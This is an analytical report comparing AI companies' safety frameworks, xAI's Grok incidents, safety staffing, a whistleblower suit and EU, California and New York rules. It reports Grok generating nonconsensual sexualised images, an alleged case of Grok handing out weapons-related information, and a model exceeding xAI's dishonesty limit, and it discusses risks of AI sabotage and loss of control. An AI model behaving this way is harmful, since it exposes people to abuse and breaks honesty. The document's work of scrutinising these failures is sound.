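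These suits rely on consumer law, which a company can break by making false claims about a product's safety. False statements in a safety framework might break it too. If so, a voluntary framework could expose a company to more legal risk than the Seoul commitments, which have no penalties, and companies would have a reason to word their frameworks vaguely.

The EU investigation concerns X's duties under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that platforms should not be able to leave integrated services out of their assessments. Safety frameworks have a similar weakness, but the EU rules are legally binding, and the European Commission can penalise a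 platform for an inadequate assessment. Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the investigation in December 2026.

### Incidents later in 2026

Reuters found in February that, despite the January restrictions, Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users warned that the subjects had not consented. The company did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Grok on X, in the app and on the website in January. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable".

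Sexual content seems to remain a large part of Grok's use. Herald Business, citing two former employees who spoke to The Information, reports that it accounts for more than half of Grok's traffic. In its filing for a stock market listing, SpaceX disclosed that xAI's models generated 10 billion images a month in early 2026, but not how many were sexual. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that the filing mentions "Spicy" mode among the company's business risks. But xAI's June 2026 framework does not mention the mode.

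In November 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people gathered by its AI agent, Grok Bot. The regulator called the practice a serious concern, and X confirmed that it had suspended it, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The practice fell under privacy law rather than the framework then in force, but this was another case in which the company changed its behaviour only after outsiders objected.

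### Safety staff and the dismissal case

Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The figure comes from two people familiar with the company. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size is more directly relevant to the framework than the images are.

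Herald Business reports that xAI had about six safety staff in late 2025 and that the team has shrunk since. Both reports could be right if xAI hired a few people late in the year. Siddiqui and colleagues also describe a recruitment drive after the image scandal that apparently did not lead to lasting growth. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither explains who counted as safety staff. Engineers on other teams may have done some of the safety work.

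Even six is very few for a company that released at least four models between July and November 2025. In that period, xAI also had to test those models, write the framework and publish model cards. A shortage of staff might explain why some cards were late or lacked detail. It would also make risk owners less useful, since someone responsible for a risk needs people to test for it and the authority to delay a product.

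Responsibility seems to have been unclear in practice. X's safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with concerns. Three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour then announced in early December that they were leaving, just before the image feature opened to everyone. Their reasons are not known. xAI may have appointed replacements immediately, but it has never published the names of its risk owners. Other staff reportedly left because they objected to working on sexual content, including an AI companion called Ani.

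Employees also described pressure to increase use. After Musk returned to xAI full time in 2025, he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to Grok. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, found that average daily downloads of the app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January from the same period in December. The scandal may have caused part of that rise, which would have given the company a commercial reason to respond slowly.

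#### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, who worked on post-training at xAI, alleges in a lawsuit filed in California state court that the company fired him in retaliation for raising safety concerns. He says he warned leaders about discriminatory behaviour and about Grok giving out information related to weapons of mass destruction. He claims xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders.

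Mullick reports that in the suit Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, and not Musk. Kim accuses Ba of opposing safety measures and putting rapid development first. He is seeking damages and a declaration that xAI and SpaceX violated California labour law. Neither company had publicly responded when Mullick reported on the suit.

The August 2025 framework was in force when xAI dismissed Kim, but its promise of protection from retaliation covered anonymous reports of non-compliance. Kim seems to have raised his concerns openly, and they may have been about weak safeguards in general. Even if his account is accurate, xAI could therefore have kept to the letter of its promise, though the dismissal would still have discouraged the kind of warning the promise was supposed to protect.

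If Kim proves his claims, they will be more informative about catastrophic risks than any of the public incidents, because some of his warnings concerned weapons of mass destruction. For now they are one side's account, but the court may eventually obtain internal messages and test results that outsiders cannot otherwise see.

### What the incidents suggest about catastrophic risks

The changes to Grok's instructions are the most relevant of the public incidents because xAI lists system prompts among its safeguards against misuse. xAI said that an employee altered the prompt without approval in May 2025. If so, an employee could also have weakened the instructions that tell Grok to refuse dangerous requests. Pre-release tests would not catch a change made after release.

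Filters for biological and chemical weapons are separate from the system prompt, so a bad system prompt would not remove all protection. xAI may also have tightened its controls since July 2025. But none of its frameworks specifically requires new tests after the system prompt changes.

The image scandal is a weaker guide. Many people wanted the image feature, so xAI could have lost users and revenue by restricting it. Very few customers want help with a pathogen, so xAI would lose little business by blocking those requests. The company could easily be careful about biological weapons even if it is careless about sexual images, and Grok 4.6's near-perfect refusals in SpaceXAI's own biology tests are consistent with this. The scandal is more worrying for cyberattacks and autonomous agents, because customers there pay for the same capabilities that are dangerous.

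Monitoring on X would also be much less useful against a catastrophe. Millions of people could see the images, and complained. Someone planning a biological attack would use a private chat, and the harm might be irreversible by the time anyone noticed. xAI acknowledges in its 2025 frameworks that private use limits what outsiders can report. In January it restricted the public account first, which suggests it responded more to public pressure than to its own monitoring.

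Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere have shorter lists of known incidents than xAI, but this is only weak evidence that their models are safer. Grok replies in public to anyone on a large social network, while most people use the other companies' models in private or inside a business, where similar failures could go unnoticed. But visibility does not explain the whole difference. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the biggest AI companies have typically placed strict limits on editing images of people, and that xAI loosened such limits.

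The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. A company whose safeguards had an intolerable 10% chance of failing catastrophically each year would still have a 73% chance (0.9³) of getting through three years without a disaster. xAI's record since Grok's launch in 2023 is therefore consistent with both adequate safeguards and dangerously weak ones.

### Who answers for xAI's commitments now

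SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. It renamed the AI business SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. xAI signed the Seoul commitments, and SpaceX does not seem to have adopted them separately. The renamed business probably still has to honour them, since a change of owner or name does not cancel a public promise.

Only xAI LLC makes commitments in the June 2026 framework, although SpaceX had owned it for four months. SpaceX can now decide how many safety staff the business has and whether to delay a product. The framework's passages on assessing models and handling incidents give SpaceX's board no role.

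Plaintiffs have dealt with this by naming several companies. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) lists X Corp., two xAI companies and SpaceX. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, treats SpaceX as the company that operates X and developed Grok. The Seoul commitments have no comparable process, so SpaceX would have to state publicly that it accepts them.

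## How the texts compare with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest safety frameworks among the Western signatories, mainly because they promise more reporting and oversight. In the most detailed outside scoring, Google DeepMind's framework is closer to Microsoft's and Amazon's than to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Microsoft's promise to stop if a model cannot be made safe is now worded more firmly than Anthropic's.

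### The current terms

Anthropic's terms in the two tables below come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from two December 2025 sources, one by METR and one by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, updated with the changes that the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026.

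| Company | Risks covered | Thresholds | Testing schedule | Security against theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Two for weapons, one for each other risk | Risk report every 3–6 months; extra analysis of much more capable models | At least its current protections |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Before release and during development | Detailed for High, not for Critical |
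| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Mostly one per risk | States when it tests | A recommended level for each threshold |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, manipulation, loss of control | Four ratings for the first three risks, none for the others | Screening at least every six months | Stops most criminal groups and insiders at High |
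| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated research | One per risk | During training, before release, before major updates | A general baseline |
| xAI | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Unpublished | Full assessment at least once a year | Aims to stop insiders and state-sponsored attackers |

| Company | Internal use | Outside review | Who decides | Promise to stop |
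|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reports cover the riskiest internal models | Yearly check of procedures; review of risk reports in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Will delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Safeguards during development at Critical | Security audits; other reviews optional | Leadership; a board committee can reverse it | Halts development at Critical, with room to adjust to competitors |
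| Google DeepMind | Covered in the latest revision | Optional | Unclear | "Effectively voided", in the institute's account |
| Microsoft | Screens models during training | Optional; also internal audit | Executive officers | Pauses development and deployment |
| Amazon | No limit on use by staff | Optional | Senior leadership | Withholds the release only |
| xAI | Only if the risk is "acceptable" | Has used outside testers | Not stated | Proceeds only if the risk is "acceptable" |

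Nvidia, Cohere and Magic promise less than these six companies on most points, although Magic's halt at a fixed coding score is unusually clear.

The list of risks a framework covers is a poor guide to its strength. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons, or for cyberattacks, which the other five companies all cover. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents, which may fill some of this gap.

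### Reporting and oversight, where the gap is wide

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to describe its tests and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also report where it departed from the safeguards described in the previous report, and acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models pose nearly the same one. If it redacts the report, it has to say so, and at least 200 employees receive the full text.

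None of the other signatories promises anything comparable. Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification, Amazon promises to publish some test information at launch, and xAI promises only to document its assessments.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies are creating the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. This is a sensible precaution, because a company under commercial pressure could use that argument to justify almost anything. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can override the group, but a board committee can reverse their decision. Microsoft's board has a general oversight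 role, while Amazon and xAI give their boards no specific role.

Anthropic's arrangements for outside review are weaker than they first appear. A third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only in two cases:

- the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions
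- the Trust asks for a review

When a full review does happen, the reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it may publish its criticisms as long as it protects confidential information. Stelling and colleagues had found that none of the twelve companies with frameworks promised not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic's new review terms come close to such a promise.

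Anthropic has also disclosed failures to follow its own policy. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. By contrast, xAI published a result well above its dishonesty limit without mentioning the limit.

On paper, the companies differ widely on internal use of models. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Under Amazon's framework, the company could use such a model internally without telling anyone. The leading labs' practice is less impressive than their texts. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, and OpenAI was the only company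 to disclose even that much.

### Thresholds and security, where the gap is smaller

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have very similar thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons, while Amazon's is higher. The first three companies' thresholds depend on whether a model gives significant or meaningful help to people with some technical training, but none of the three quantifies that help.

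Anthropic is more precise about automated research. A model can cross that threshold in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

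Amazon's threshold resembles only the first of these. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress but still needed human researchers, they could cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's. But Anthropic clarified in July that a speed-up doesn't count if other factors slow progress by the same amount, so a laboratory could depend heavily on AI researchers and still be below Anthropic's threshold.

On security, Google DeepMind links its thresholds to a RAND scale that ranks defences by the strength of the attackers they can stop. This makes its goals easier to compare across companies than Amazon's long list of measures. But Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 74% for its measures against theft, the highest score of the twelve companies. Microsoft got 49%, and Anthropic and OpenAI got 40% each. xAI got zero, although it has since strengthened this part of its framework.

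### Promises to stop

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this general promise in February 2026. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

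Anthropic now promises to delay only in two scenarios, and both concern models that cross the automated research threshold:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

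If Anthropic and two competitors all have such models and one competitor is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not ahead and not every competitor is careful. A promise to pause would probably be hardest to keep and most valuable in this situation. The promises also don't cover a model that could help novices make a biological weapon but could not automate research, though Anthropic separately commits to maintaining its existing protections against that danger.

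The change was less abrupt than it may seem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the new version, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The previous version also said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capabilities without them. Still, Anthropic previously needed a reason to depart from its general promise to pause, and the new version contains no such promise.

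The other leading labs have also retreated from their safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements to competitors' behaviour, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

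Microsoft's promise to pause has no known exception for what competitors do, which makes it the firmest of the six as written. But such a promise is easy to keep until a model comes close to triggering it, and there is no public evidence that any Microsoft model has.

Companies with weaker promises have held back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for AI legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit, so the pause does not show that either scenario had arisen. OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model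 in August. The wording of a promise to stop is therefore a poor guide to which companies will stop.

### Four outside assessments

METR's comparison is the simplest. It records which frameworks contain each of nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and conditions for halting development.

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

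The Future of Life Institute's index gives companies letter grades. The institute averaged the grades of seven experts, not all of whom graded every subject. It chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, with some allowance for region, and did not include Microsoft or Amazon.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed a separate set of promises that companies made to the US government, starting in 2023. The study turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The questions included testing, security, watermarks and research on social risks, so the results concern companies' wider conduct more than their safety frameworks.

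| Company | METR: elements present, out of 9 | Stelling and colleagues: overall score | Future of Life Institute: framework grade | Wang and colleagues: White House promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- | 80% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Not graded | 73% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | Not graded | 67% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D | Not assessed |
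| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | Not graded | 50% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Not graded | Not assessed |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | Not graded | 43% |
| IBM | No framework | No framework | Not graded | 53% |
| Inflection AI | No framework | No framework | Not graded | 37% |
| Mistral AI | No framework | No framework | F | Not assessed |

The leading labs come first in every column, but Microsoft ties with them in METR's. The columns also differ in where the largest drop comes. In the scores by Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI is 13 points above Google DeepMind, which is only two points above Microsoft and Amazon. For the White House promises, the largest drop comes after Amazon.

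Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Microsoft and Amazon, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten other companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance and helps companies share information about risks. But its members are also among the richest AI developers and were all in the first group to make the promises, which may explain most of the gap.

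Even the best frameworks scored badly against the standards of older high-risk industries. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best-scoring framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Some of those best scores came from the wider signatories. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, with 50% compared with 0% for OpenAI and 10% for Google DeepMind. Nvidia scored highest for building awareness of risk into daily work.

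### What the scores measure

Three of the four assessments depend heavily on how the graders interpreted a company's wording. METR credits Microsoft, but not xAI, with setting conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for its policy on halting and Microsoft no more than 25%, even though xAI had said only that it "may" shut a system down. The two groups asked slightly different questions, but it is hard to see how xAI's policy could be stronger.

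Stelling and colleagues also wrote that no company had a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a minimum refusal rate. But xAI had a 5% limit on restricted questions from August 2025. The researchers may have mistaken this for a limit on capability, as METR apparently did.

Rankings also depend on how much weight each subject gets. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance, while Microsoft scored 25%. If governance counted double, Microsoft would overtake Google DeepMind, 19.6% to 18.8%. Neither weighting is obviously better, so Google DeepMind's two-point lead means little. No reasonable weighting would close the gap between Anthropic and Cohere.

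A letter grade can hide even more. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety frameworks, yet each received a D- in that category, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. xAI's D is only one step higher, which suggests that the reviewers saw little value in its framework or that they graded something broader than frameworks.

The assessments have also aged quickly:

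- Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy before the company dropped its general promise to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores above are probably not its latest.
- The institute stopped collecting evidence 27 days before xAI's current text took effect. Reviewers might now give xAI more credit for the risks it covers and less for its thresholds. In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute had noted xAI's numerical thresholds but found its coverage narrow.

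The graders are not neutral about what makes a good framework. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and advised Amazon on its text, so its checklist favours companies that followed the same pattern. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company, which then came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores so readers can check them.

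The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its index also considers whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. These criteria aren't part of the framework grade, but they may have contributed to xAI's overall F. A reader who thinks catastrophic risks are exaggerated could reasonably object to these criteria, but not to the finding that xAI doesn't specify who makes its decisions.

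The scores are weakest as evidence of what companies do. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a promise, not whether the promise was well designed or the company kept it. A company could earn credit for a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it, while a careful company that published little would score badly. Wang and colleagues assessed conduct, but only conduct that companies had disclosed. They also gave any company without image or audio models all four points for watermarking, or 13% of the total.

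## What the companies did when EU, California and New York rules arrived

Five of the nine wider signatories have signed the whole EU Code of Practice, and xAI has signed one of its three chapters. Only Microsoft and xAI seem to have revised their safety frameworks in response to the new rules. Both frameworks now cover more risks, but Microsoft relaxed two of its schedules, and xAI removed the only limits that outsiders could check. None of the nine is known to have been penalized under these rules.

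### What each rule requires of a framework

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the EU Code or by other means.

The chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must describe the safeguards for each tier, estimate when a model will reach the next one, and review the framework at least once a year. The review must cover any cases in which the company broke its own rules. The company must define tiers for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss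 of control and harmful manipulation.

Before launching a model, the company also sends the EU's AI Office a report with all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. None of the wider signatories is known to publish that much.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must all publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates, must also publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

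The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics for a large developer's framework, including thresholds, outside assessors and the company's internal use of its models. It sets no thresholds itself and does not ban the release of any model. It constrains large developers mainly through a separate clause that makes it a violation for them to break their own frameworks.

New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same tests for who is covered and requires companies to address the same ten topics. But New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them only to describe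 how they approach it.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for a framework | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Who receives the framework | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public | The public |
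| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), is far larger than the American ones. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, it would be $3 billion, or 3,000 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

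### Who signed the EU Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed these signatories in September 2026. The Commission says new signatures may take some time to appear.

| Company | EU Code | Reason given | Published framework and the three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Whole Code | None known | Names all three |
| Amazon | Whole Code | None known | Older than all three |
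| Cohere | Whole Code | None known | Older than all three |
| Mistral AI | Whole Code | None known | No published framework |
| IBM | Whole Code | None known | No published framework |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Considers the other rules harmful | Cited SB 53 in December 2025 and the EU Code in June 2026 |
| Nvidia | Not listed | None known | No known statement |
| Magic | Not listed | None known | Older than all three |
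| Inflection AI | Not listed | None known | No published framework |

xAI announced its choice on 31 July 2025, two days before the EU duties began. Outlook Business (2025) reported that the company objected to the chapters on transparency and copyright. xAI still has to meet the law's requirements on both subjects, but it must show this without the Code.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company with a covered model has to comply with the EU's rules anyway, and signing the Code is probably the easiest way to do so. A signature is therefore weak evidence of unusual concern about safety.

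A company may also sign the safety chapter without having or planning a systemic-risk model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but it is then expected to specify which of its models will follow the chapter. IBM's signature may therefore have little effect beyond transparency and copyright, which concern every provider of general-purpose models.

### Which models the laws cover

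None of the wider signatories seems to have published a list of the models it considers covered. xAI has come closest to saying that it is covered, by writing in December 2025 that its framework complied with SB 53. Its affiliates include X and SpaceX, so it easily passes the revenue test.

Training compute roughly indicates whether the rules cover some of the other companies' models. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each took about 7 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, which is below every threshold. Nvidia may therefore have no model that the strictest EU duties cover, which would be a simple reason not to sign the safety chapter.

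Microsoft's next model, MAI-Base-2, reportedly has 80 billion active parameters. If Microsoft trained it on as many tokens as its predecessor, pre-training took about 1.6 × 10^25 operations (6 × 80 billion × 33.55 trillion). That would be above the EU threshold but about a sixth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The California law would cover the model only if later training used more than five times as many operations as pre-training.

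The California and New York laws may therefore not cover most of the wider signatories' models for now. California's legislators apparently accepted this, since they wrote they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But they acknowledged that such companies might pose catastrophic risks later, and required the state to review the definitions every year from 2027.

New York will soon make it easier to tell which companies are covered. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The regulator will publish the names of companies that have filed. But a company missing from the list could either be outside the law or have failed to file, and failing to file carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

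### How the rules changed Microsoft's framework

Microsoft says its February 2026 revision followed the completion of the EU, California and New York rules. The revision added the two risks that the EU rules require companies to cover and that the first version lacked: loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Some changes made to align with the law loosened commitments. Microsoft gave "regulatory obligations" as its reason for discussing improvements every twelve months instead of every six. The EU Code and SB 53 both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft could have kept its stricter schedule. It cited industry standards as its reason for ending its six-monthly deeper tests.

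For a covered model, the EU Code requires measurable tiers for both new risks, but Microsoft has not yet published any. Its research on them was unfinished in February, so any unpublished version of its framework probably lacked them then too. This was not necessarily a breach, because Microsoft may not have had a covered model at the time. The missing tiers will matter if the company releases a product based on MAI-Base-2 in the EU.

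### What xAI copied from the EU Code and what it left out

xAI took much of its June 2026 text directly from the EU Code. Its promise to proceed with a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable is the Code's own sentence, with "xAI" in place of "Signatories". The list of ways to gather information about a risk, from web searches to community consultations, is also nearly identical.

The Code follows the promise with measures that a company "will" take if the risk is not acceptable, including withholding, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has a list of three measures in the same place, but xAI only "may" take them, and the list does not include withdrawal or recall. Two of the measures concern which features different users can get, and the third is to repeat the assessment.

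xAI also left out the Code's requirement to give independent evaluators free access to its models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code lets companies publish only a summary, so this requirement and the undisclosed risk tiers could be in a fuller document that xAI has sent to the AI Office.

The June text is harder to reconcile with California's law, SB 53. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. xAI's removal of both numerical release limits was almost certainly material, but the document contains no justification or list of changes. It also has almost nothing on outside assessors, one of the ten topics the law requires frameworks to cover. xAI may have published an explanation elsewhere or kept a separate document for California. Otherwise, it may have broken the law.

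SB 53 gives employees who report risks more protection than xAI's framework now does. The law requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on critical safety risks. Developers must also send monthly updates to the person who made the report and may not retaliate.

### Why an EU filing can be invisible

Companies that follow the EU Code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of approving it. They have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information from the summary, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential.

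A company can skip the public summary if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, roughly meaning they add no risk beyond that of a model already judged acceptable. This exemption would suit a developer that trails its rivals. Mistral's lack of a public framework is therefore weak evidence about what it has given the AI Office. It may have filed a detailed framework, or it may have no covered model and so nothing to file.

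The public also cannot see incident reports. The Code gives companies up to 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental health or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The sexualised images that Grok posted in January 2026 may have required such a report, but outsiders cannot tell whether xAI filed one.

SB 53, by contrast, requires a large developer to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its own website. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. If a covered company has no framework on its website, that is much stronger evidence of a breach. However, companies send summaries of risks from internal use to a state office confidentially, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

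#### Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere and Mistral

None of these four companies is known to have written a framework for SB 53 or said whether the law covers it, though such documents may exist.

| Company | Known publication | Most likely explanation for the lack of an SB 53 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 framework | Unclear; depends on how much compute its largest models used |
| Nvidia | Framework in force from August 2025 | Its largest known recent model is well below 10^26 operations |
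| Cohere | February 2025 framework | Probably below the compute threshold, and perhaps the revenue one |
| Mistral AI | None | Probably below the compute threshold, and perhaps the revenue one |

Amazon's case is the most pressing because the company released Ergo on 1 December 2026. If Ergo is a systemic-risk model, the Code required Amazon to approve a framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the EU market, or by 17 November if it launched there on 1 December.

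Amazon's February 2025 framework would not have satisfied the Code. It has no tiers for manipulation or loss of control, and it does not mention open weights. The Code requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning and that account for how a model is released. Amazon therefore either has a newer framework that it has not published, considers Ergo outside the strictest EU rules, or is not following the Code it signed. The first two explanations are plausible, and Amazon could settle the question by publishing Ergo's training compute and a short summary of any new framework.

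### Whether the laws improved the frameworks

The laws seem to have made xAI more punctual. It published its overdue full framework in August, 18 days after the EU duties began, and the next version in December, just before California's SB 53 took effect. Public criticism may have contributed to the August version, but the December version was clearly a response to SB 53.

Microsoft also broadened its framework to cover harmful manipulation and loss of control, probably because the EU Code requires both. The Seoul commitments would have allowed Microsoft to leave them out indefinitely.

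However, the laws may also discourage precise promises. When Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's dishonesty limit in August 2025, the company faced only criticism. If a covered model had done the same after 1 January 2026, California could have sought up to $1 million for breaking the framework. By July, xAI had dropped its published limits. There is no evidence that it did so to avoid a fine, and a fine of that size would hardly matter to SpaceX. But a company's lawyers would still have a good reason to prefer a vague term like "acceptable risk" to a number like "less than 5%".

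Microsoft kept its detailed thresholds and its promise to pause after the laws arrived, which is evidence that companies do not have to become vague. xAI therefore had a choice when it removed its public limits or moved them into a confidential document. If the AI Office has those limits, it can check compliance better than the public could, because it can request access to the model, but the public can no longer notice a breach.

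The American laws were unlikely to make weak frameworks much stronger. A California Assembly committee called SB 53's approach "very light-touch" and said it relied on transparency to ensure safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, similarly found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The laws have improved punctuality and coverage more than they have produced limits that outsiders can check, though this conclusion rests on only two companies. The laws have not visibly changed the frameworks published by Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere, and they are not known to have led Mistral, IBM or Inflection to publish one.

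### Enforcement so far

The EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues", which the AI Office had already held during the previous year. If these talks fail, the Commission can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, issue fines, or ask a company to withdraw a model.

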